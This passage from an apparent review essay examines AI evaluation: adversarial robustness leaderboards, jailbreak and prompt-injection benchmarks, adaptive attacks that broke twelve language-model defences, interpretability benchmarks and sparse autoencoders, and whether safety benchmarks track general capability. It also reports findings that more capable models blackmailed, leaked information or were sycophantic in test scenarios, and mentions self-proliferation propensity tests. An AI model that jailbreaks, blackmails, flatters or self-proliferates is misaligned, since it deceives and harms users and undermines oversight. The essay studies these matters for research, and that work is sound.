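RobustBench could automate its test because it used a very narrow definition of an attack. A computer stores a pixel's colours as values from 0 to 255. On the main leaderboard, an attacker may change each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In symbols, a classifier *f* is robust on a photograph *x* with the correct label *y* if

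f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, with all values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A cat is still a cat after such a small change, so researchers can use the original labels to score the model without anyone having to judge the altered pictures. A fixed limit also lets researchers compare results from different years. Madry's version of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy in 2018. The best model in the RobustBench report, from March 2021, kept 66.6% on the same collection of tiny photographs at practically the same limit. The tests were not identical, so the size of the gain is approximate, but there was clearly some progress, even though the best model still failed on a third of the pictures.

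The definition leaves out most of what a real attacker could do. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign has no reason to keep every colour within eight steps of the original, and could put a sticker on the sign instead. Kurakin and colleagues had already pointed out that a model trained to resist small changes everywhere may not resist large changes to the background. Croce and colleagues say that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

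The leaderboard also made it easy to overlook the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered photographs. RobustBench compares robust models with one another, and *VanillaBench* (2026) adds the ordinary models that it leaves out. Recent robust models come closer to ordinary ones on unaltered photographs than early robust models did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder collections. This matters to a company choosing a model, since most of the images it handles will not come from an attacker.

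### Language models have no such boundary

By the mid-2020s much of this research had moved from photographs to chatbots and agents. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this made progress harder to measure. Nicholas Carlini worked on both this paper and the 2018 re-examination. The paper says that the field has still not solved the photograph problem after a decade of work, and that its new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

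Their main example is jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to a photograph makes the classifier label it wrongly. Neither condition carries over to jailbreaks. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so an AI judge usually decides whether an output is harmful, as in many red-teaming contests. The input also has no natural limit, because a model should refuse to give dangerous instructions however someone asks. Without a limit, it is hard to say what counts as an attack. For example, Rando and colleagues describe a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no interesting weakness.

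An AI judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If a company protects its model with a filter that resembles the judge, it blocks whatever the judge would mark as harmful. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even though the filter and the judge may miss the same harmful answers. Researchers also have to measure whether the defended model is still useful, as AgentDojo does for agents, and people will disagree about that too.

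Results are also harder to reproduce. Companies update their models without notice, so two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems. To study a trojan properly, a researcher should train the same model with and without it, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument. The best is that researchers are finally working on real security problems, whereas the small-change test was only a stand-in for them. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but say the improvement is mostly in ordinary cases, with hardly any in the worst case. TSAIL's scores at NIPS 2017 show why this distinction matters.

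They want each paper to state which of two purposes it serves. A paper about real-world security doesn't need to define harm precisely to show that a dangerous attack works. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should study a small, well-defined problem, as the photograph researchers did. They argue that a field that can't make progress on small problems has little hope of solving larger ones.

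This is persuasive about jailbreaks but less so about agents. Rando and colleagues count prompt injection as difficult in six of the seven ways they list, the same number as jailbreaks, yet they acknowledge that its success can often be measured directly. For example, one can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email. In many scenarios of the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, a program checked for the forbidden action. Organisers can define exactly what the agent must not do, even when they can't limit what an attacker writes.

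Adaptive testing did not carry over well to language models either. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 recent defences for these models, most of which had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The defences' developers had usually tested them with fixed lists of attacks or weak automatic searches, much the same mistake that Athalye and colleagues had identified seven years earlier with an older kind of model. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put more effort into them, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, and none was robust.

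People from the earlier field tried to bring its standards with them. Five of RobustBench's creators later helped to build JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them. But JailbreakBench hasn't settled how to measure an attack's success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attack success rates, cites at least three other works that question how researchers report or compare those rates.

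### Interpretability before it had shared tests

Unlike image researchers, who agreed on what a correct answer was, interpretability researchers usually have no known answers to check their methods against, because nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers typically presented a new method with their own demonstration that it worked.

In *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers compared new methods with old ones in improvised ways. They give the example of "faithfulness", a popular measure of how well a proposed explanation accounts for a model's behaviour. Some researchers used it to test whether the parts they had found help the model do a task, while others used it to test whether those parts reproduce everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes. Many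 studies mixed the two, for example by searching for parts that meet one standard and then measuring them against the other.

Benchmarks already existed for single families of methods or particular tasks. MIB was meant to compare different families on the same tasks. It was also openly intended to influence the field, and describes a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

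### How MIB scores an explanation

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find a circuit, the components and connections inside a network that carry out a task. One task is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. The evaluators leave the proposed circuit alone and replace the activity in the rest of the network with activity from a similar sentence with a different answer. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit probably contains the parts that matter.

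The score starts from *m*, a number for how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative. For a circuit C in a full network N, faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ means that the evaluators have overwritten everything. Suppose *m* is 5 for the full network, −3 with everything overwritten, and 3 when only the circuit is intact. Then f = (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so the circuit accounts for three quarters of the preference.

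A larger circuit usually scores higher, so MIB measures *f* at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and combines the results in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio is the average of *f* over all sizes, and higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance is the average gap between *f* and 1, and zero is best.

The performance ratio and the distance correspond to the two meanings of faithfulness. A circuit can have an *f* of 1.4 if it leaves out parts of the network that were lowering the model's performance. This improves its performance ratio but counts as an error of 0.4 in the distance. A researcher who wants to know why a model makes mistakes needs the distance, because leaving out the parts that cause them improves the performance ratio.

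In the other track, a method has to find where a model stores a particular concept. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may represent that it has to carry a one. The evaluators replace the model's activity at the location the method identified with its activity from another sum, 30 + 47, which has nothing to carry. If the location is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the expected effect.

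Entrants can practise on a public test set, but official scores come from a private one. For the sentence task, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public one.

Mueller and colleagues also built a small answer key by training a model to contain a known circuit, much as the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge planted trojans. The results raise a doubt about the main scores, because a circuit that reproduces a model's answers may not be the mechanism that the model uses. One slow method, which measures the effect of each connection exactly, had the best distance of any method on the sentence task, at 0.02, when tested on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On the model with the known circuit, it got an AUROC of 28%, worse than the 44% for random guesses. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, or that measuring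 connections one at a time misses how they work together. The two results come from different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

### The 2025 shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, turned MIB into a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from only four teams. Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other.

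The entries improved on the baselines. One team averaged the results of several existing methods, which raised the performance ratio from 1.63 to 1.88 on the sentence task with a small Qwen model. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed direction from one set of examples to the next. It did especially well on distance, although on several tasks the baselines were already so close to zero that there was little left to gain. There was no clear winner, because the best method depended on which of the two scores was used. Two of the three teams had results for only three of the 11 combinations of model and task, which also made comparison harder.

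The team in the other track made larger gains. On Meta's Llama 3.1, one of its methods raised the average score for locating the country a city belongs to from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible can find almost any concept, including one the model doesn't use. The method itself may learn the concept from the training data and then pass the swap test. They say researchers need further checks before accepting the result. The team's simpler method did about as well, so it looks like the better choice.

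The scoring was not fully independent, because two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, co-wrote an entry in the circuit track. Everyone's scores came from the same private test, and there is no sign that the pair had an unfair advantage. In such a small field it may be hard to find qualified organisers who have no method of their own to enter, but DARPA's arrangement with NIST had avoided this problem.

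### Sparse autoencoders and the simple baseline

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of interpretability researchers changing their minds about a method. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that researchers train to rebuild this list by adding together a few items (hence "sparse") from a large dictionary. The network learns the dictionary during the same training, so researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for. They hope that each item, or feature, will correspond to something a person can recognise. For example, the activity for the word "Paris" might break down into features for cities, France and capitals.

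Researchers mostly judged a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations and how few features it needed. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that a new design gave a better trade-off between the two. The company's interpretability team was heavily committed to sparse autoencoders. In an earlier progress update, it had named its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and studying the basic science behind them.

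A better trade-off does not show that the features are useful, so *SAEBench* (2025) scores autoencoders on a wider range of measures. These include whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, whether removing features makes a model lose knowledge of a subject, and whether one feature has taken over part of what another should detect.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler tools. It notes that earlier successes had each come from a single detailed example, with baselines of varying quality, and that researchers had published few negative results. The task was probing, which means detecting from a model's internal activity whether a concept is present. The main baseline was logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied directly to that activity. On average, it did better than probes built on autoencoder features, even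 in the difficult conditions where the authors had expected autoencoders to help. Adding autoencoders to a set of baseline methods gave no consistent improvement.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how easily the researchers could have reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted the autoencoders to win and several times got promising results, but each time the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. They add that how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs its input may be a poor guide to its performance on the tasks people care about.

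Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Simple linear probes (classifiers that give each number in the model's internal activity a fixed weight and add up the results) did better than sparse autoencoders and took little compute to run. The team announced that, because of this and parallel work, it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being.

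MIB's results pointed the same way. The table gives scores on its concept track for Google's Gemma 2 model, averaged over the model's layers.

| Concept | Supervised method | Ordinary neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 95% | 84% | 73% |
| Position of that answer in the list | 77% | 63% | 51% |
| Carrying a one in addition | 31% | 33% | 32% |
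| Continent that a city is on | 75% | 66% | 64% |

The supervised method has an advantage because it trains directly on the quantity that MIB measures. Comparing autoencoders with ordinary neurons, the individual numbers in the model's activity, is fairer and more damaging to the case for autoencoders. Researchers built autoencoders because single neurons are hard to interpret, but the autoencoders' features did no better than the neurons.

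A defender of sparse autoencoders could object to these tests because a probe can find only a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of. An autoencoder might reveal one that nobody had thought to look for, which a safety researcher would want if a model had hidden aims. This is a fair objection to the comparisons with probes, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* says that other uses can't be ruled out.

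Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested discovery more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew every feature the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from the activity of a real language model in ways that matter, but a method that recovers so few features from data made to test it needs strong evidence from elsewhere. Researchers have also begun to question the tests, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

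### How far did the tests cause the changes?

Neither correction began with a leaderboard. Athalye and colleagues published their re-examination two years before RobustBench, and the NIPS contest had given high rankings to a kind of defence that its organisers knew was weak against an informed attacker. At Google DeepMind, the team changed its priorities after running its own experiments. One member later explained that several attempts to put autoencoders to practical use had failed, technical faults had been accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived.

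The re-examination did depend on habits that shared tests had encouraged. Each of the nine papers named a public image dataset and a limit on how much an image could be changed, so its claim was precise enough for someone else to disprove. Before MIB, claims to have found a faithful circuit were often too vague to disprove. The autoencoder studies needed less preparation, because anyone can run logistic regression on the same data and compare the results.

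RobustBench made it routine to correct inflated claims about defences. Showing that a single defence was weak had taken an expert's work, but an automatic test could expose an inflated claim and flag when its own figure was probably still too high. Language models have no test that is as easy to run and as widely accepted, which may be one reason why inventors of defences for them repeated the old mistakes. Another possible reason is that many of these inventors were new to the field. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke can't show which explanation is right.

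It is harder to say whether RobustBench narrowed its field. The best entries in its report were all improved versions of adversarial training, which looks like a small example of the monoculture Koch and Peterson describe. But researchers had good reason to choose adversarial training before the leaderboard existed, because it had survived the 2018 re-examination and most of its rivals had not. The small-change definition was also older than RobustBench, which adopted it because researchers already used it widely. The exclusion rules are a more likely cause of narrowing, since randomised defences could not be ranked, though nobody has counted how many people gave up work on them because of the rules.

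MIB has had little time to narrow the range of methods, and four teams are too few to redirect a field. If it becomes more popular, it will probably favour methods that locate a known concept over methods that look for unknown ones, because only the former can be scored against a known answer. Its tasks also have clear right answers, focus on cases that the models usually get right, and do not include deception or hidden aims.

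A researcher could measure the effect of these tests much better by taking a random sample of public papers on defences from each year since 2016 and recording whether the inventors tried adaptive attacks. If the share rose after the 2018 re-examination and stayed level after RobustBench, the re-examination would deserve most of the credit. The same count for language-model papers would show how much of this practice was lost when research moved from photographs to text.

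## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Safety benchmarks can mislead researchers, much as reconstruction accuracy did with sparse autoencoders. A developer may report a better score for truthfulness or ethics when it has only trained a more capable model. A 2024 study found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined could mislead in this way. Later work supports a weaker version of that finding. It also shows that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often rank models differently, which may be just as serious a problem.

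### Comparing a safety score with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a check that anyone with enough test results can run. Safetywashing is their word for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose SafeBench contest had asked entrants to distinguish the two.

The check has three steps.

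1. Give a set of models some ordinary capability benchmarks, and put the results in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Standardise each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the rest.
2. Find the first principal component. This is a set of weights *w*, one for each benchmark, with squares that add up to 1. Of all such sets, it is the one that makes the models' weighted totals differ most. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
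3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

In symbols, the capabilities score of model *i* is

cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

and, if no two models tie, the capabilities correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and *m* is the number of models. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

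Here is an invented example with five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest score.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −1.0 (2) | 45 (2) | 90 (5) |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.5 (1) | 35 (1) | 80 (4) |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 (3) | 62 (4) | 70 (3) |
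| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 (4) | 58 (3) | 50 (1) |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 (5) | 75 (5) | 60 (2) |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A's 40 becomes (40 − 60) / 14.1 = −1.41. Its maths score is average, so it becomes 0. When there are only two benchmarks and their scores rise and fall together, their weights are always equal, at 1/√2 or about 0.71. Model A's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × 0 = −1.0.

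Only C and D change places between the capability and truthfulness rankings. Each moves by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. A buyer who has seen the capability results therefore learns little more from the truthfulness test. On resistance to flattery, four models move by three ranks each, so Σd² = 36 and ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.80, which suggests that the more capable models resist flattery less well.

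### The results for 26 chat models

Ren and colleagues built their capabilities score from 12 benchmarks, including tests of medical knowledge, school mathematics and common sense. They applied it to 26 chat models (models with extra training to follow instructions), all from 2024 or earlier and with downloadable weights. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. They report correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means a correlation of 0.822.

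| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge, standing in for people, rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
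| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Knows little that would help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

The top four are very high. ETHICS correlated more strongly with the capabilities score than did four of the 12 tests used to calculate that score. TruthfulQA scores also had a correlation of 83.1% with the estimated computation used to train each model. A developer could therefore improve its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and then announce progress on truthfulness.

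The researchers reversed any benchmark on which a high number meant danger, so a higher score always means a safer model. The correlation of −66.8% for sycophancy therefore means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The benchmark is still related to capability, since its scores correlated with capability about as strongly as the popular Chatbot Arena ranking did (62.1%), but in the opposite direction.

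WMDP is the extreme case. It is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and a model that knows more biology will naturally know more dangerous biology. It would look like another capability benchmark if its scores weren't reversed so that lower accuracy counts as safer. The direction of a benchmark's correlation with capability matters as much as its strength. Ren and colleagues still consider WMDP fairly safe from safetywashing because bigger models get worse safety scores, which nobody can advertise as progress.

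The results also show that benchmarks said to measure the same thing can have very different correlations. ANLI, a set of language puzzles chosen because they fooled the models of their day, and the jailbreak tests are both presented as measures of robustness. ANLI's correlation was 81.5%, while all three kinds of jailbreak test had negative correlations. Among tests of image models, scores on naturally confusing photographs were closely correlated with ordinary accuracy (97.9%), but resistance to the small, deliberate pixel changes described in the previous section was negatively correlated with it (−41.8%). Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the correlation instead of arguing about whether a topic sounds like safety. That is good advice, and the study applied it to its own authors' work. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had worked on three of the benchmarks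 it tested. ETHICS did poorly, while MACHIAVELLI and WMDP did better.

### When the metric alone decides

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is useful for safety because a person can then use the model's confidence to decide when to check its work.

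One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model states and what turns out to be true. Another is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, compares each group's confidence with the share that were right, and takes the square root of the average squared gap. Lower scores are better on both.

Suppose Model X answers 90% of questions correctly and always says it is 80% sure, while Model Y answers 60% correctly and always says it is 60% sure. Y is perfectly calibrated and X is ten percentage points too modest. If we score only the answer each model chose, the Brier score splits into two parts:

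Brier score = (share right − confidence)² + share right × (1 − share right)

For X this is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. For Y it is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. X gets the better (lower) Brier score despite being worse calibrated, because it is right more often, which makes the second term smaller.

Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better), but only a 20.1% correlation with the reversed calibration error. The models, questions and stated confidences were the same in both cases. These figures use accuracy on MMLU, not the general capabilities score, so they don't belong in the table above.

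On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, calibration error had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy, which is above the 40% that the study treats as low but far below the Brier score's 99.2%. The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on a single model, but it is misleading when used to compare models of different ability.

### Does a high correlation disqualify a benchmark?

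Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, ordinary commercial development will improve it anyway, and safety researchers should work on something else. They want differential progress, which is work that improves safety more than it improves everything else. Because money for safety research is scarce, this is a sensible rule for choosing projects, though a weaker one for deciding which properties matter.

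A correlation describes the order of the models, not how good any of them is. In the five-model example, suppose every developer adopts a training method that adds ten points to its model's truthfulness score. All five models become more truthful, but the correlation stays at 0.90. Even when the correlation is high, then, safety research may still be able to raise the score, and scale may not raise it far enough. If the best model still gives false medical advice one time in ten, that error rate matters to a hospital whatever the correlation is.

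The correlation might also arise because companies that can afford large models can also afford more safety training, which would make capability and safety rise together even if neither affected the other. The study partly tested this by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which had learned to predict text but had not gone through chat training. TruthfulQA's correlation was still 69.7%, so differences in chat training can't explain most of it.

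The claim that around half of safety benchmarks are compromised depends on which benchmarks are counted. GPQA is included because its creators hoped that hard questions would support experiments in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work their supervisors can't fully judge. Those experiments mainly test how well the supervisor does with help, so using GPQA for them doesn't imply that a model with a high score is safe. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly reward helpful answers. Ren and colleagues are right that laboratories have called this "alignment", but readers who never thought of it as safety will find the claim less alarming.

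Researchers can still use a benchmark that correlates highly with general ability by holding the model fixed. If a team applies a new method to a single model and its TruthfulQA score rises while its general ability stays level, added capability can't be the reason. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last, because early researchers on image corruption used metrics that controlled for general ability and later ones moved away from them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the metric, as calibration error does. Where no such metric exists, comparing one model before and after a change gives better evidence than a leaderboard of many models.

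### What a low correlation leaves open

A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a capabilities correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues advise designing benchmarks with low correlations, but they also say that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". Their advice needs this warning because a designer could follow it by adding noise to a test.

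Their own appendix gives a reason for caution. It lists correlations for base and chat models separately.

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI, rule violations | 8.3% | −52.9% |

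The strong correlations with capability for TruthfulQA and sycophancy are similar in base and chat models, but those for BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of social bias, change sign. Training may have changed how capability relates to bias, or the correlations may be mostly noise. The jailbreak result has a more obvious explanation. Base models have had no training to refuse, so a more capable one probably gives a more competent answer to a harmful request, and chat training weakened that link.

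These correlations have wide margins of error, which the study does not report. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around Discrim-Eval's 33.2% would run from just below zero to about 64%, a range that includes both low and high correlations by the study's standards. The real uncertainty is greater because the models are not independent; eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

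### What happened with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 calculation exactly on a large set of models from 2025 and 2026. The closest study is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models, including some from OpenAI's GPT-5 generation, on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and dropped eight whose rankings looked unreliable. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, then compared how those in each group ranked the models.

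Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. This agrees with the direction of the 2024 result, but the difference in average strength was only 0.04, or 0.06 among models released from October 2024 onwards. Desai and colleagues ignored the sign when measuring strength, so a strong negative correlation counts as strong. Their method also differs from the 2024 one, since they did not calculate a single score for general ability or remove its influence.

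Desai and colleagues also found that two capability benchmarks for the same concept usually ranked the models in a similar order, but two safety benchmarks for the same concept often did not. The average correlation was 0.29 lower for safety concepts, and the gap grew from 0.21 among older models to 0.38 among newer ones. A company could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which bias test it picked. Desai and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several things that aren't correlated.

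The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject. Scores tended to agree across benchmarks that used an AI judge to grade answers, whatever those benchmarks were meant to measure. Models' gender-bias scores on one benchmark were more similar to their racial-bias scores on the same benchmark than to their gender-bias scores on a different one.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, found a much lower correlation, about 0.10, between its safety score and models' ratings on LMArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the most inclined to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated and did much better on safety. The two correlations are not comparable, however, because *PropensityBench* used LMArena to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues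 had classed the same ranking, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark and used it to measure safety.

### How far the choice of models matters

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and three other independent researchers examined benchmarks for AI agents. They added models in stages and reported what changed, which incidentally showed how unstable such correlations are.

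An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models disappeared when 18 models were compared. Among the seven, models that were good at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions (the R-Judge benchmark) were more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves (AgentHarm). The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so a correlation based on half a dozen models may be due to chance.

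Correlations with capability also changed when the sample of models was larger. One test gave models the chance to blackmail someone or leak information in invented scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 among 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from +0.08 with 21 models to +0.34 with 41. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, which is a reason to distrust both sets of numbers.

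The choice of metric made an even bigger difference on R-Judge, where a model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. The official metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores. The share of safe records classified correctly, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16.

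F1 has a worse fault here. Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

That beat five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The Inverse Scaling Prize's logic task had the same weakness.

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models by this measure, but it was also one of the weakest on science questions, and the main score can't show how much of its apparent safety was incompetence. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both look at whether a model goes along with harmful requests,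 so AgentHarm probably does measure some real unwillingness to do harm. The correlation is very uncertain, though, with a range of 0.17 to 0.97 when they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer.

### Construct validity, explained with a bias benchmark

All these problems concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers rely on questionnaires because they cannot observe traits such as extraversion directly. Researchers cannot observe safety directly either, so they rely on benchmarks.

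BBQ is a widely used benchmark for social bias. In an example from Desai and colleagues, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't specify who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype about men.

A model that picks a person when the passage lacks the answer may be biased, or it may just be bad at noticing that the answer is missing. Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 such questions right. The first picks the stereotyped person in 15 of its 30 mistakes and the other person in the other 15. The second picks the stereotyped person in 29 of its 30 mistakes. Only the second shows a clear bias, but their accuracy is identical.

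When psychologists validate a test, they check that its results agree with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity). BBQ accuracy fails both checks. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 stronger than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

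BBQ also has questions where the passage does supply the answer. They are included for contrast and in effect test reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 76.8% for these questions, and complain that Google DeepMind presented results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models. BBQ's creators had made the purpose of these questions clear, so the fault lay with Google DeepMind's claim rather than the benchmark.

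A test can also lose validity when models change. WMDP is meant to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. When Desai and colleagues gave 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model refused to answer 666, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. The model therefore scored low, although it may know the answers and reveal them to someone who gets past the refusals. For the older models in the 2024 study, low scores were more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge.

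### The review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with such problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. An OpenAI model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

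For each article, a reviewer answered questions about the phenomenon to be measured, the task chosen to represent it, the metric used to score the task, and the claim based on the result. A weakness in any of these can undermine the claim. In the BBQ example, the phenomenon is social bias, the task is answering questions about people in short passages, the metric is accuracy, and the claim is that the model is unbiased.

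Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About four in ten took material from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easiest to get. Just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

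Only 16% used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing models. This is the easiest fault to fix, because a researcher can calculate a margin of error from the number of questions and the scores, without a theory of harm or bias.

These shortcomings affect people outside research. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what matters*, a plain-language summary of the review, that the EU's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". A regulator who assumes that a benchmark measures what its name suggests could approve a system for the wrong reason.

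The review is weaker evidence about safety benchmarks in particular than its headline number suggests. Alignment made up 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 benchmarks, and the main percentages cover all subjects together. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many that developers use before a release. Judging the articles was partly subjective, and two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A benchmark may also be valid even if its article never defends its validity. The 16% figure is probably more reliable than the judgements about definitions, because a reader can easily see whether a paper reports uncertainty.

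Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and turn them into a checklist. The second column below applies each one to a bias benchmark like BBQ.

| Recommendation | What it could mean for a bias benchmark |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State which groups and kinds of unfairness the test covers, and which it leaves out |
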